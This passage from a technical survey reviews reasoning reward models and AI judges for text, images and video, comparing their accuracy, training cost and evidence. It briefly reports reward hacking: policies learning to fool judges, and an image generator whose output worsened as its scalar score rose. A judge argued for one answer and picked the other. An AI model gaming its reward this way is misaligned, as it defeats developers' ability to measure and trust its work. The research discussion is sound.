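They do less to prevent the opposite mistake. On 860 of the 14,632 pairs, the fast verdict was right and the reasoned one wrong. A perfect router that always picked the correct mode would have scored 98.9 on RewardBench, 92.2 on RM-Bench and 90.3 on JudgeBench. No real router could reach those scores, because some of the disagreements are chance, and choosing the better of two noisy verdicts in hindsight inflates the score. Still, a better signal than confidence could close some of the gap, since a judge can be confidently wrong.

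*CAMEL* (2026) uses nearly the same method and also finds that, across several models and benchmarks, the gap between the two verdict probabilities predicts whether a judge is right.

### The economics of training

A judge used for answer selection has to run on every question a user asks, whereas a judge used in training is no longer needed once the policy is trained. Using more compute for judging is therefore easier to justify in training, if it produces a better policy.

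Voting is also a weaker alternative to a reasoning judge on open-ended tasks. For a mathematics problem, a developer can reward answers that match the majority answer or, better, a known one. But eight essays or eight replies to a worried patient have no common answer to count, so the remaining alternatives are a scalar model or a judge that gives its verdict without reasoning first.

Training with a reward model takes many judgments. *PAIR* (2026), which rewards every step an AI agent takes, estimates that a typical production run needs about 1,500 reward computations per training step, or 770,000 over 500 steps. By its figures, a language model takes 2.8 hours on a graphics processor to make 20,000 judgments, so 770,000 would take about 108 hours. Comparing responses requires even more judgments. *RRC* compares each of eight responses with each of eight anchors and takes eight votes per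 comparison, which makes 512 judgments for a single prompt. Adding votes or anchors improved the policy by less each time, and with 256 anchors the improvement leveled off or slightly reversed.

Even so, a slow judge slows down the whole run much less than these numbers suggest, because each training step also includes generating responses and updating the policy's weights, and many judgments can run in parallel. *PaTaRM* (2025) compared the time per training step with a scalar model and with a generative judge that writes out its evaluation. With 8-billion-parameter models, using the generative judge instead of the scalar model increased the step time from 987 to 1,230 seconds, or 25 percent. With 14-billion-parameter models, the time rose from 1,149 to 1,599 seconds, or 39 percent.

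Xie, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, measured judging time separately from the rest of training. They trained a 4-billion-parameter policy on science questions, each with its own rubric, and compared two judges. One was an 8-billion-parameter model that generated a yes-or-no verdict on each criterion. The other was a *probe*, a small classifier that uses the internal state of a 1.7-billion-parameter model to estimate the probability that the response meets the criterion. The generative judge used 10.7 times as much judging time as the probe (25 hours compared with 2.3), but the whole run took only 1.26 times as long.

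The cheaper judge, a probe, also produced the better policy. GPT-4o, grading by the rubrics, gave that policy an average of 0.643 out of 1, compared with 0.594 for the policy trained with the generative judge and 0.232 for the untrained policy. Fitting the probe took 500 responses labeled by GPT-4o, at a cost of about $2.43. But this isn't a fair test of generation, because the judges also differed in size. When Xie and colleagues built a probe on the same 8-billion-parameter model as the generative judge, the policy trained with it scored 0.506, below the generative judge's 0.594. They suggest that the larger probes gave too many responses nearly the same high score, which leaves GRPO with little to learn from. The probe was also trained on labels from GPT-4o, which graded the final policies, while the generative judge was not. The experiment doesn't test reasoning either, because the generative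 judge gave its verdicts without a rationale.

These comparisons give each judge the same number of training steps, not the same compute. A developer who saves a fifth of the time by using a fast judge could use it for more steps, a larger policy or more responses per prompt. A training version of Singhi and colleagues' study would fix the total compute budget, train a policy with each judge until the budget ran out, and have people rate the results. Without such a study, the best evidence is that a reasoning judge can add as little as a quarter to the length of a run. That modest increase is worthwhile if it prevents the policy from learning the judge's mistakes, but wasted if a direct verdict would have done as well.

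Developers can also do the reasoning before the run begins, as Skywork AI partly did when it used reasoning models to label data for its scalar models.

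## Reasoning reward models for images and video

Developers of image and video generators also need reward models, and the early ones were scalar. *Unified Multimodal Chain-of-Thought Reward Model through Reinforcement Fine-Tuning* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes two of them. ImageReward was trained on 137,000 comparisons by human experts. HPSv2 is a version of CLIP, a model that measures how well an image matches a caption, fine-tuned to predict which of two generated images people prefer. Later, developers built scorers on *vision-language models*, which can read both images and text and can write, so they can critique a picture before scoring it.

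A visual judge has to work out what a picture shows, while a judge of text receives the exact words of a response. If the visual judge mistakes a blue cup for a red one, its verdict will rest on that mistake even if its reasoning is sound. Its critique may also read well but describe things that aren't there, which people can detect only by looking at the picture. Taste also matters more for images than for text. Jin, Cai and colleagues (2026) argue in *Z-Reward* that a reward model should predict a spread of scores instead of a single one because people disagree so much about beauty and realism.

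Some visual judges compare text answers to a question about an image, using the image as evidence. Others compare generated images or videos by how well they match the user's prompt.

### Text answers about images

In *R1-Reward*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter judge to compare text answers. They collected 200,000 preference pairs and first trained the judge to imitate GPT-4o's rationales. They then used reinforcement learning on only the harder pairs, where GPT-4o had needed at least two attempts to reach the labeled verdict or had failed three times.

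When the reward depended on the verdict alone, the judge sometimes argued for one answer and then chose the other. The team therefore had another model check whether the verdict followed from the reasoning:

$$R = R_{\text{result}} \times (1 + 0.5\,R_{\text{consistency}}) + 0.5\,R_{\text{format}}$$

A correctly formatted response earns 2 if its verdict is correct and agrees with its reasoning, 1.5 if the verdict is correct but contradicts the reasoning, and 0.5 if the verdict is wrong. A rationale that misdescribes the image can still earn the full reward if it leads to the correct verdict.

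The training algorithm, Reinforce++, normalizes rewards over a whole batch, so once the judge was usually right, its rare mistakes destabilized the model. If 255 of 256 judgments are correct, for example, the wrong one gets an advantage of about −16. Training collapsed unless the team discarded advantages beyond ±3 and limited how far a token's probability ratio could move the update.

The table shows accuracy on VLRewardBench for four judges with the same base model and training pairs.

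| Judge | Overall | Hallucination questions | Reasoning questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scalar | 56.4 | 56.0 | 48.7 |
| Hybrid (critique, then computed score) | 60.8 | 62.3 | 59.3 |
| Imitation of GPT-4o's rationales | 64.8 | 72.3 | 60.0 |
| R1-Reward | 71.9 | 85.7 | 64.8 |

The biggest gain came on questions that test whether an answer describes something absent from the image. But the comparison favors the bottom two judges, which compare both answers together, while the scalar and hybrid judges score each answer separately. More data also helps a scalar model. IXC-2.5-Reward, trained on over a million pairs, scored 65.8 overall and beat R1-Reward on general questions, 84.7 to 63.8. Voting over 15 judgments raised R1-Reward's overall score to 76.5.

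### Removing the rationale

UnifiedReward-Think, the judge built by Wang and colleagues, handles both jobs, for images and for video. Its training has three stages:

1. The judge imitates GPT-4o's rationales for 5,000 pairs of generated images, keeping only those with correct verdicts.
2. It writes its own rationales for about 100,000 pairs covering all the tasks, and learns from the ones that reach the right verdict.
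3. GRPO trains it on the pairs it got wrong, with one point for a correct verdict and one for the right format.

The judge scores each candidate on several criteria, and the candidate with the highest total wins. The team argues that a correct verdict therefore shows that the reasoning was sound. But a judge could pick a winner first and then choose scores to match, as STEP-GRM's developers feared. In the paper's example of two pictures of a boy eating ramen, the preferred picture wins on all three criteria.

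The team also tested the finished judge with its rationale left out. The image and video columns exclude tied pairs.

| Version | Text answers about images | Generated images | Generated video |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 67.5 | 70.9 | 77.2 |
| GRPO without reasoning | 69.0 | 71.3 | 78.4 |
| Full training, with rationale | 73.8 | 72.5 | 82.3 |
| Full training, rationale left out | 73.1 | 71.9 | 81.6 |

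Leaving out the rationale at inference lowered performance by at most 0.7 points. Most of the benefit therefore came from training on rationales, and a developer could keep nearly all of it without generating long outputs. GRPO without reasoning achieved much less, but it also skipped the second training stage, so reasoning may not explain the whole gap.

As with R1-Reward, the largest improvement was on hallucination questions, where accuracy rose from 58.1 to 72.7, and was still 70.5 without a rationale. Scores on reasoning questions barely changed. The training data contained no ties, and when tied video pairs were counted, the trained judge scored 57.8 without its rationale, below the starting model's 60.7.

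### RationalRewards: critiques from preference labels

Most image datasets record which picture people preferred but not why. In April 2026, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *RationalRewards*, used a larger model to supply the reasons. Their data were 30,000 pairs of edited images and 50,000 pairs of images generated from text. The method treats the critique as a latent variable, as LatentRM does, but a separate teacher proposes critiques after seeing the label:

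1. The teacher, Qwen3-VL-32B, sees both images and the human preference. It scores each image from 1 to 4 on following the prompt, visual and physical quality, any written text and, for edits, preserving the original image.
2. The teacher reads its critique again without the label and predicts the preferred image. The team keeps the critique if the prediction matches the label, as 72 percent did.
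3. The teacher scores each image alone, using the critique of the pair as a hint.
4. A student with 8 billion parameters learns to write both kinds of critique without seeing the label.

The paper says that the second step removes hallucinated critiques, but that step's prompt contains only the user's instruction and the critique, not the images. A critique that invents a distorted hand in the rejected image would pass easily. The critique also names a winner on each criterion, so the teacher can often recover the label without weighing the reasons.

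The student still scored 80.1 percent on edited images in GenAI-Bench, compared with 76.3 for its teacher and 65.7 for the scalar model EditReward. Another student, which imitated the teacher without preference labels, scored 62.8, so the labels evidently helped a great deal. But the paper doesn't include a scalar model trained on the same 80,000 pairs, so the comparison with EditReward can't separate the benefit of critiques from that of the labels and the base model.

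### Using the critiques to improve a generator

The team then trained three image generators with reinforcement learning, using one of three judges: RationalRewards, MultiReward (an older scalar reward), or the untrained 32-billion-parameter teacher. The table shows the average over the ten categories of UniGenBench++, which tests how well images match prompts.

| Source of the reward | FLUX.1-dev | SD-3.5-Medium | Qwen-Image |
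|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 61.0 | 60.7 | 78.4 |
| MultiReward (scalar) | 60.1 | 59.6 | 75.6 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B, untrained as a judge | 64.6 | 62.7 | 79.6 |
| RationalRewards | 67.9 | 65.8 | 81.1 |

These are averages of the paper's category scores. The paper's listed overall scores match them for the untrained generators but are 1.5 to 4.8 points higher for the generators trained with RationalRewards, and the paper doesn't explain the difference. RationalRewards ranks first either way. However, training with it lowered SD-3.5-Medium's score for written text from 15.2 to 10.1, while training with MultiReward raised it to 21.8.

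Wang and colleagues argue that reasoning protects against reward hacking, because a judge that has to justify each score can't easily inflate it. In their sample images, Qwen-Image's output got visibly worse as its score rose under the scalar reward, but not under RationalRewards. This is encouraging, but it doesn't show that reasoning made the difference, because the judges differ in many other ways. The Meta and Yale experiment with text showed that a policy can learn to fool even a judge that reasons at length.

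A critique can also improve an image without any training. The judge scores the generated image, and if any score is below 3, it rewrites the prompt and the generator makes a new image. The table shows scores on ImgEdit-Bench, a test of image editing.

| Method | Flux.1 Kontext | Qwen-Image-Edit |
|---|---|---|
| Original generator | 3.52 | 4.27 |
| Training with EditReward (scalar) | 3.66 | 4.25 |
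| Training with RationalRewards | 3.84 | 4.38 |
| Revising prompts with RationalRewards | 4.01 | 4.43 |

Judging adds about 0.4 seconds per image, while training one generator takes about 384 GPU-hours. The 0.4 seconds doesn't include the time to make the second image, which is added to every request. The paper is also inconsistent about the last row. Its abstract presents prompt revision as an alternative to training, but one passage attributes the same scores to revising prompts for generators that had already been trained.

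A test of physically realistic editing offers some evidence that the critiques identify real faults. Rewriting prompts without looking at the result raised Flux.1 Kontext's score from 41.1 to 45.3, and rewriting them after a critique raised it to 48.1. Training with RationalRewards raised it to 44.3.

### Z-Reward: a reasoning teacher and a direct student

UnifiedReward-Think kept most of its accuracy when it judged without a rationale, though its developers had not designed it to do so. Z-Reward, released in June 2026, was designed to judge this way. A 27-billion-parameter teacher reasons about each image, and a 9-billion-parameter student learns to predict the teacher's scores directly.

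Annotators at Alibaba rated images for prompt match, realism, aesthetics and physical plausibility, in half-point steps from 1 to 5. They consulted 15 to 20 example images for each whole score on each criterion and compared images from the same prompt before settling on a rating. The examples would take more than 300,000 tokens, too many to show a judge model each time, so the judge has to learn the scale from the ratings.

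After reasoning, the teacher's expected score $\mu$ is the probability-weighted average of its possible scores. If the human rating is $\hat{s}$, one part of its reinforcement learning reward is

$$r = 1 - \frac{|\mu - \hat{s}|}{S_{\max} - S_{\min}}$$

where $S_{\max}$ and $S_{\min}$ are the ends of the scale. An expected score of 3.9 for an image that people rated 3.5 earns 0.9. Another part rewards the teacher for matching the gap between the human ratings of two images. The team also trains the score probabilities directly on the human ratings, which gives faster feedback than reinforcement learning alone. Jin and colleagues admit that this can occasionally make the score depend less on the reasoning.

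The student then learns by minimizing

$$\text{KL}\big(q_T(s \mid p, I, d, \rho)\,\|\,q_\phi(s \mid p, I, d)\big)$$

Here $q_T$ and $q_\phi$ are the teacher's and student's probabilities for score $s$, given prompt $p$, image $I$ and criterion $d$. Only the teacher has the rationale $\rho$. If the teacher assigns 60 percent probability to a score of 4 and 30 percent to 3.5 after reasoning, the student learns to assign the same probabilities without the rationale.

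The table shows agreement with human preferences on the team's own test set.

| Training | 27B model | 9B model |
|---|---|---|
| Human scores only, no reasoning | 81.4 | 74.6 |
| GRPO, with reasoning | 86.0 | 77.0 |
| Z-Reward's teacher method, with reasoning | 89.6 | 84.0 |
| Distillation from the 27B teacher, no written reasoning | – | 88.6 |

The student, which learned to reproduce only the teacher's final answers, scored within a point of the teacher while writing one token instead of about 750. It also beat a student of the same size that learned to reproduce the teacher's reasoning and scored 83.1.

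The student's 14-point lead over ordinary training isn't all due to reasoning. The teacher was three times as large as the student, and full score distributions carry more information than single ratings. A student trained on the score distributions of a 27-billion-parameter model that didn't reason would show how much the reasoning added, but the paper doesn't include one.

Direct scoring also helps with training generators. The student computes its score without sampling a rationale, which would interrupt the gradient, so the team can calculate how small changes to the image would affect the score and use that gradient to train the generator. On 400 prompts, professional annotators compared images from before and after this training without knowing which was which. They preferred the trained generator's image 41.3 percentage points more often than the original's. This is stronger evidence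 of real improvement than a score from another model, but the experiment didn't include a generator trained with a conventional scalar reward, so it can't show that distilled reasoning made the reward better.

### Think, then Score: a separate scorer for video

*Think, then Score* (Wang, Li and colleagues, May 2026) keeps the written critique but separates it from the score. Its 8-billion-parameter model, DeScore, writes a critique of a video and then, like the text hybrids, computes a score from the video and critique together. It learned from 22,000 pairs of generated videos that people had compared on how well they matched the prompt.

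In the first stage, the model trains on ready-made critiques with the Bradley-Terry loss. The team randomly hides the critique from the scorer in some examples so that it has to use the video too and may still score correctly when the critique is wrong. In the second stage, GRPO improves the critiques while the Bradley-Terry loss keeps training the scorer. Without that loss in the second stage, accuracy on VideoGen-Bench fell from 76.8 to 64.8.

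GRPO rewards critiques for the right format, accurate scores on each criterion, and length. The paper says the length reward discourages verbosity, but the formula gives the full reward to any critique of 2,000 tokens or more.

The next table compares versions built on the same base model, with ties excluded on the two outside benchmarks.

| Version | Held-out pairs | GenAI-Bench | VideoGen-Bench |
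|---|---|---|---|
| Scalar, no critique | 58.8 | 58.5 | 58.9 |
| First stage, with critique | 61.5 | 63.6 | 65.4 |
| First stage, with critique sometimes hidden | 65.6 | 68.5 | 67.2 |
| Generative judge, trained with GRPO | 68.3 | 69.7 | 71.2 |
| DeScore | 73.4 | 76.5 | 76.8 |

The top two rows are the cleanest comparison, because both versions had the same preference pairs and training settings. Critiques added 2.7 points on familiar data and 5.1 and 6.5 on the outside benchmarks. This supports the view that reasoning helps a judge generalize. The scalar version is weak, though. VideoAlign, an outside scalar model with more training data, scored 72.8 and 72.2 on those benchmarks, so DeScore's lead over a good scalar model is about 4 points.

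Wang and colleagues also offer a mathematical reason for separating the score. If a critique has $T$ tokens, GRPO's gradient adds up $T$ random terms, so its variance grows at least in proportion to $T$. But their training loss divides by the critique's length, and the simplified gradient in their proof leaves this out. Dividing the sum by $T$ divides its variance by $T^2$, so the proof doesn't show that longer critiques make this version of GRPO less stable. In their experiments, the generative judge's accuracy did fluctuate more during training.

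The team used DeScore to train a small video generator, Wan-2.1-1.3B, by two methods. Its aesthetic score on the benchmark VBench rose from 0.547 to 0.645 with one and 0.615 with the other, and the four other reported scores also improved. None of these scores measures how well the video matches the prompt, which is what DeScore was trained to judge. The experiment also compares the trained generators only with the original, so it doesn't show whether a scalar reward would have done as well.

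### Do the errors come from perception or reasoning?

*Mitigating Perceptual Judgment Bias in Multimodal LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) tested this question directly on judges. It altered correct responses either by making only their claims about the image false or by corrupting their reasoning as well. Judges reliably rejected responses with both kinds of error, but were substantially less accurate when the visual claims were false and the reasoning still sounded plausible. Sometimes a judge misread the image. In other cases it perceived the image correctly but still failed to penalize the false claim, so better vision alone wouldn't solve the problem. The proposed remedy uses GRPO to train the judge to rank the correct response first, the response with only false visual claims second, and the response with both errors last.

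Other evidence comes from models that solve visual problems instead of judging answers. *More Thought, Less Accuracy?* (2025) classified the errors of one reasoning model and found that 55 percent were in perception and 33 percent in logic. Perception also got worse as the reasoning went on, especially with detailed photographs. If judges behave the same way, rewarding critiques of 2,000 tokens could be a mistake.

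Studies disagree about whether reinforcement learning improves perception. *Perception-R1* (2025) found that rewarding correct answers alone did not significantly improve it, but the test had only 50 problems and could easily have missed a real improvement. *What MLLMs Learn about When they Learn about Multimodal Reasoning* (2025) tested perception and reasoning separately and found that they improved together. Many of the remaining errors were on problems where the model could read the image and solve a text version, but couldn't do both at once. The large gains of R1-Reward and UnifiedReward-Think on hallucination questions also suggest that training can help judges check claims against an image.

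A correct verdict is weak evidence that the judge saw the image correctly. In *Do You See Me* (2025), annotators checked the written reasoning of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an older model, on visual problems and found perception errors in 29 percent of the responses with a correct final answer.
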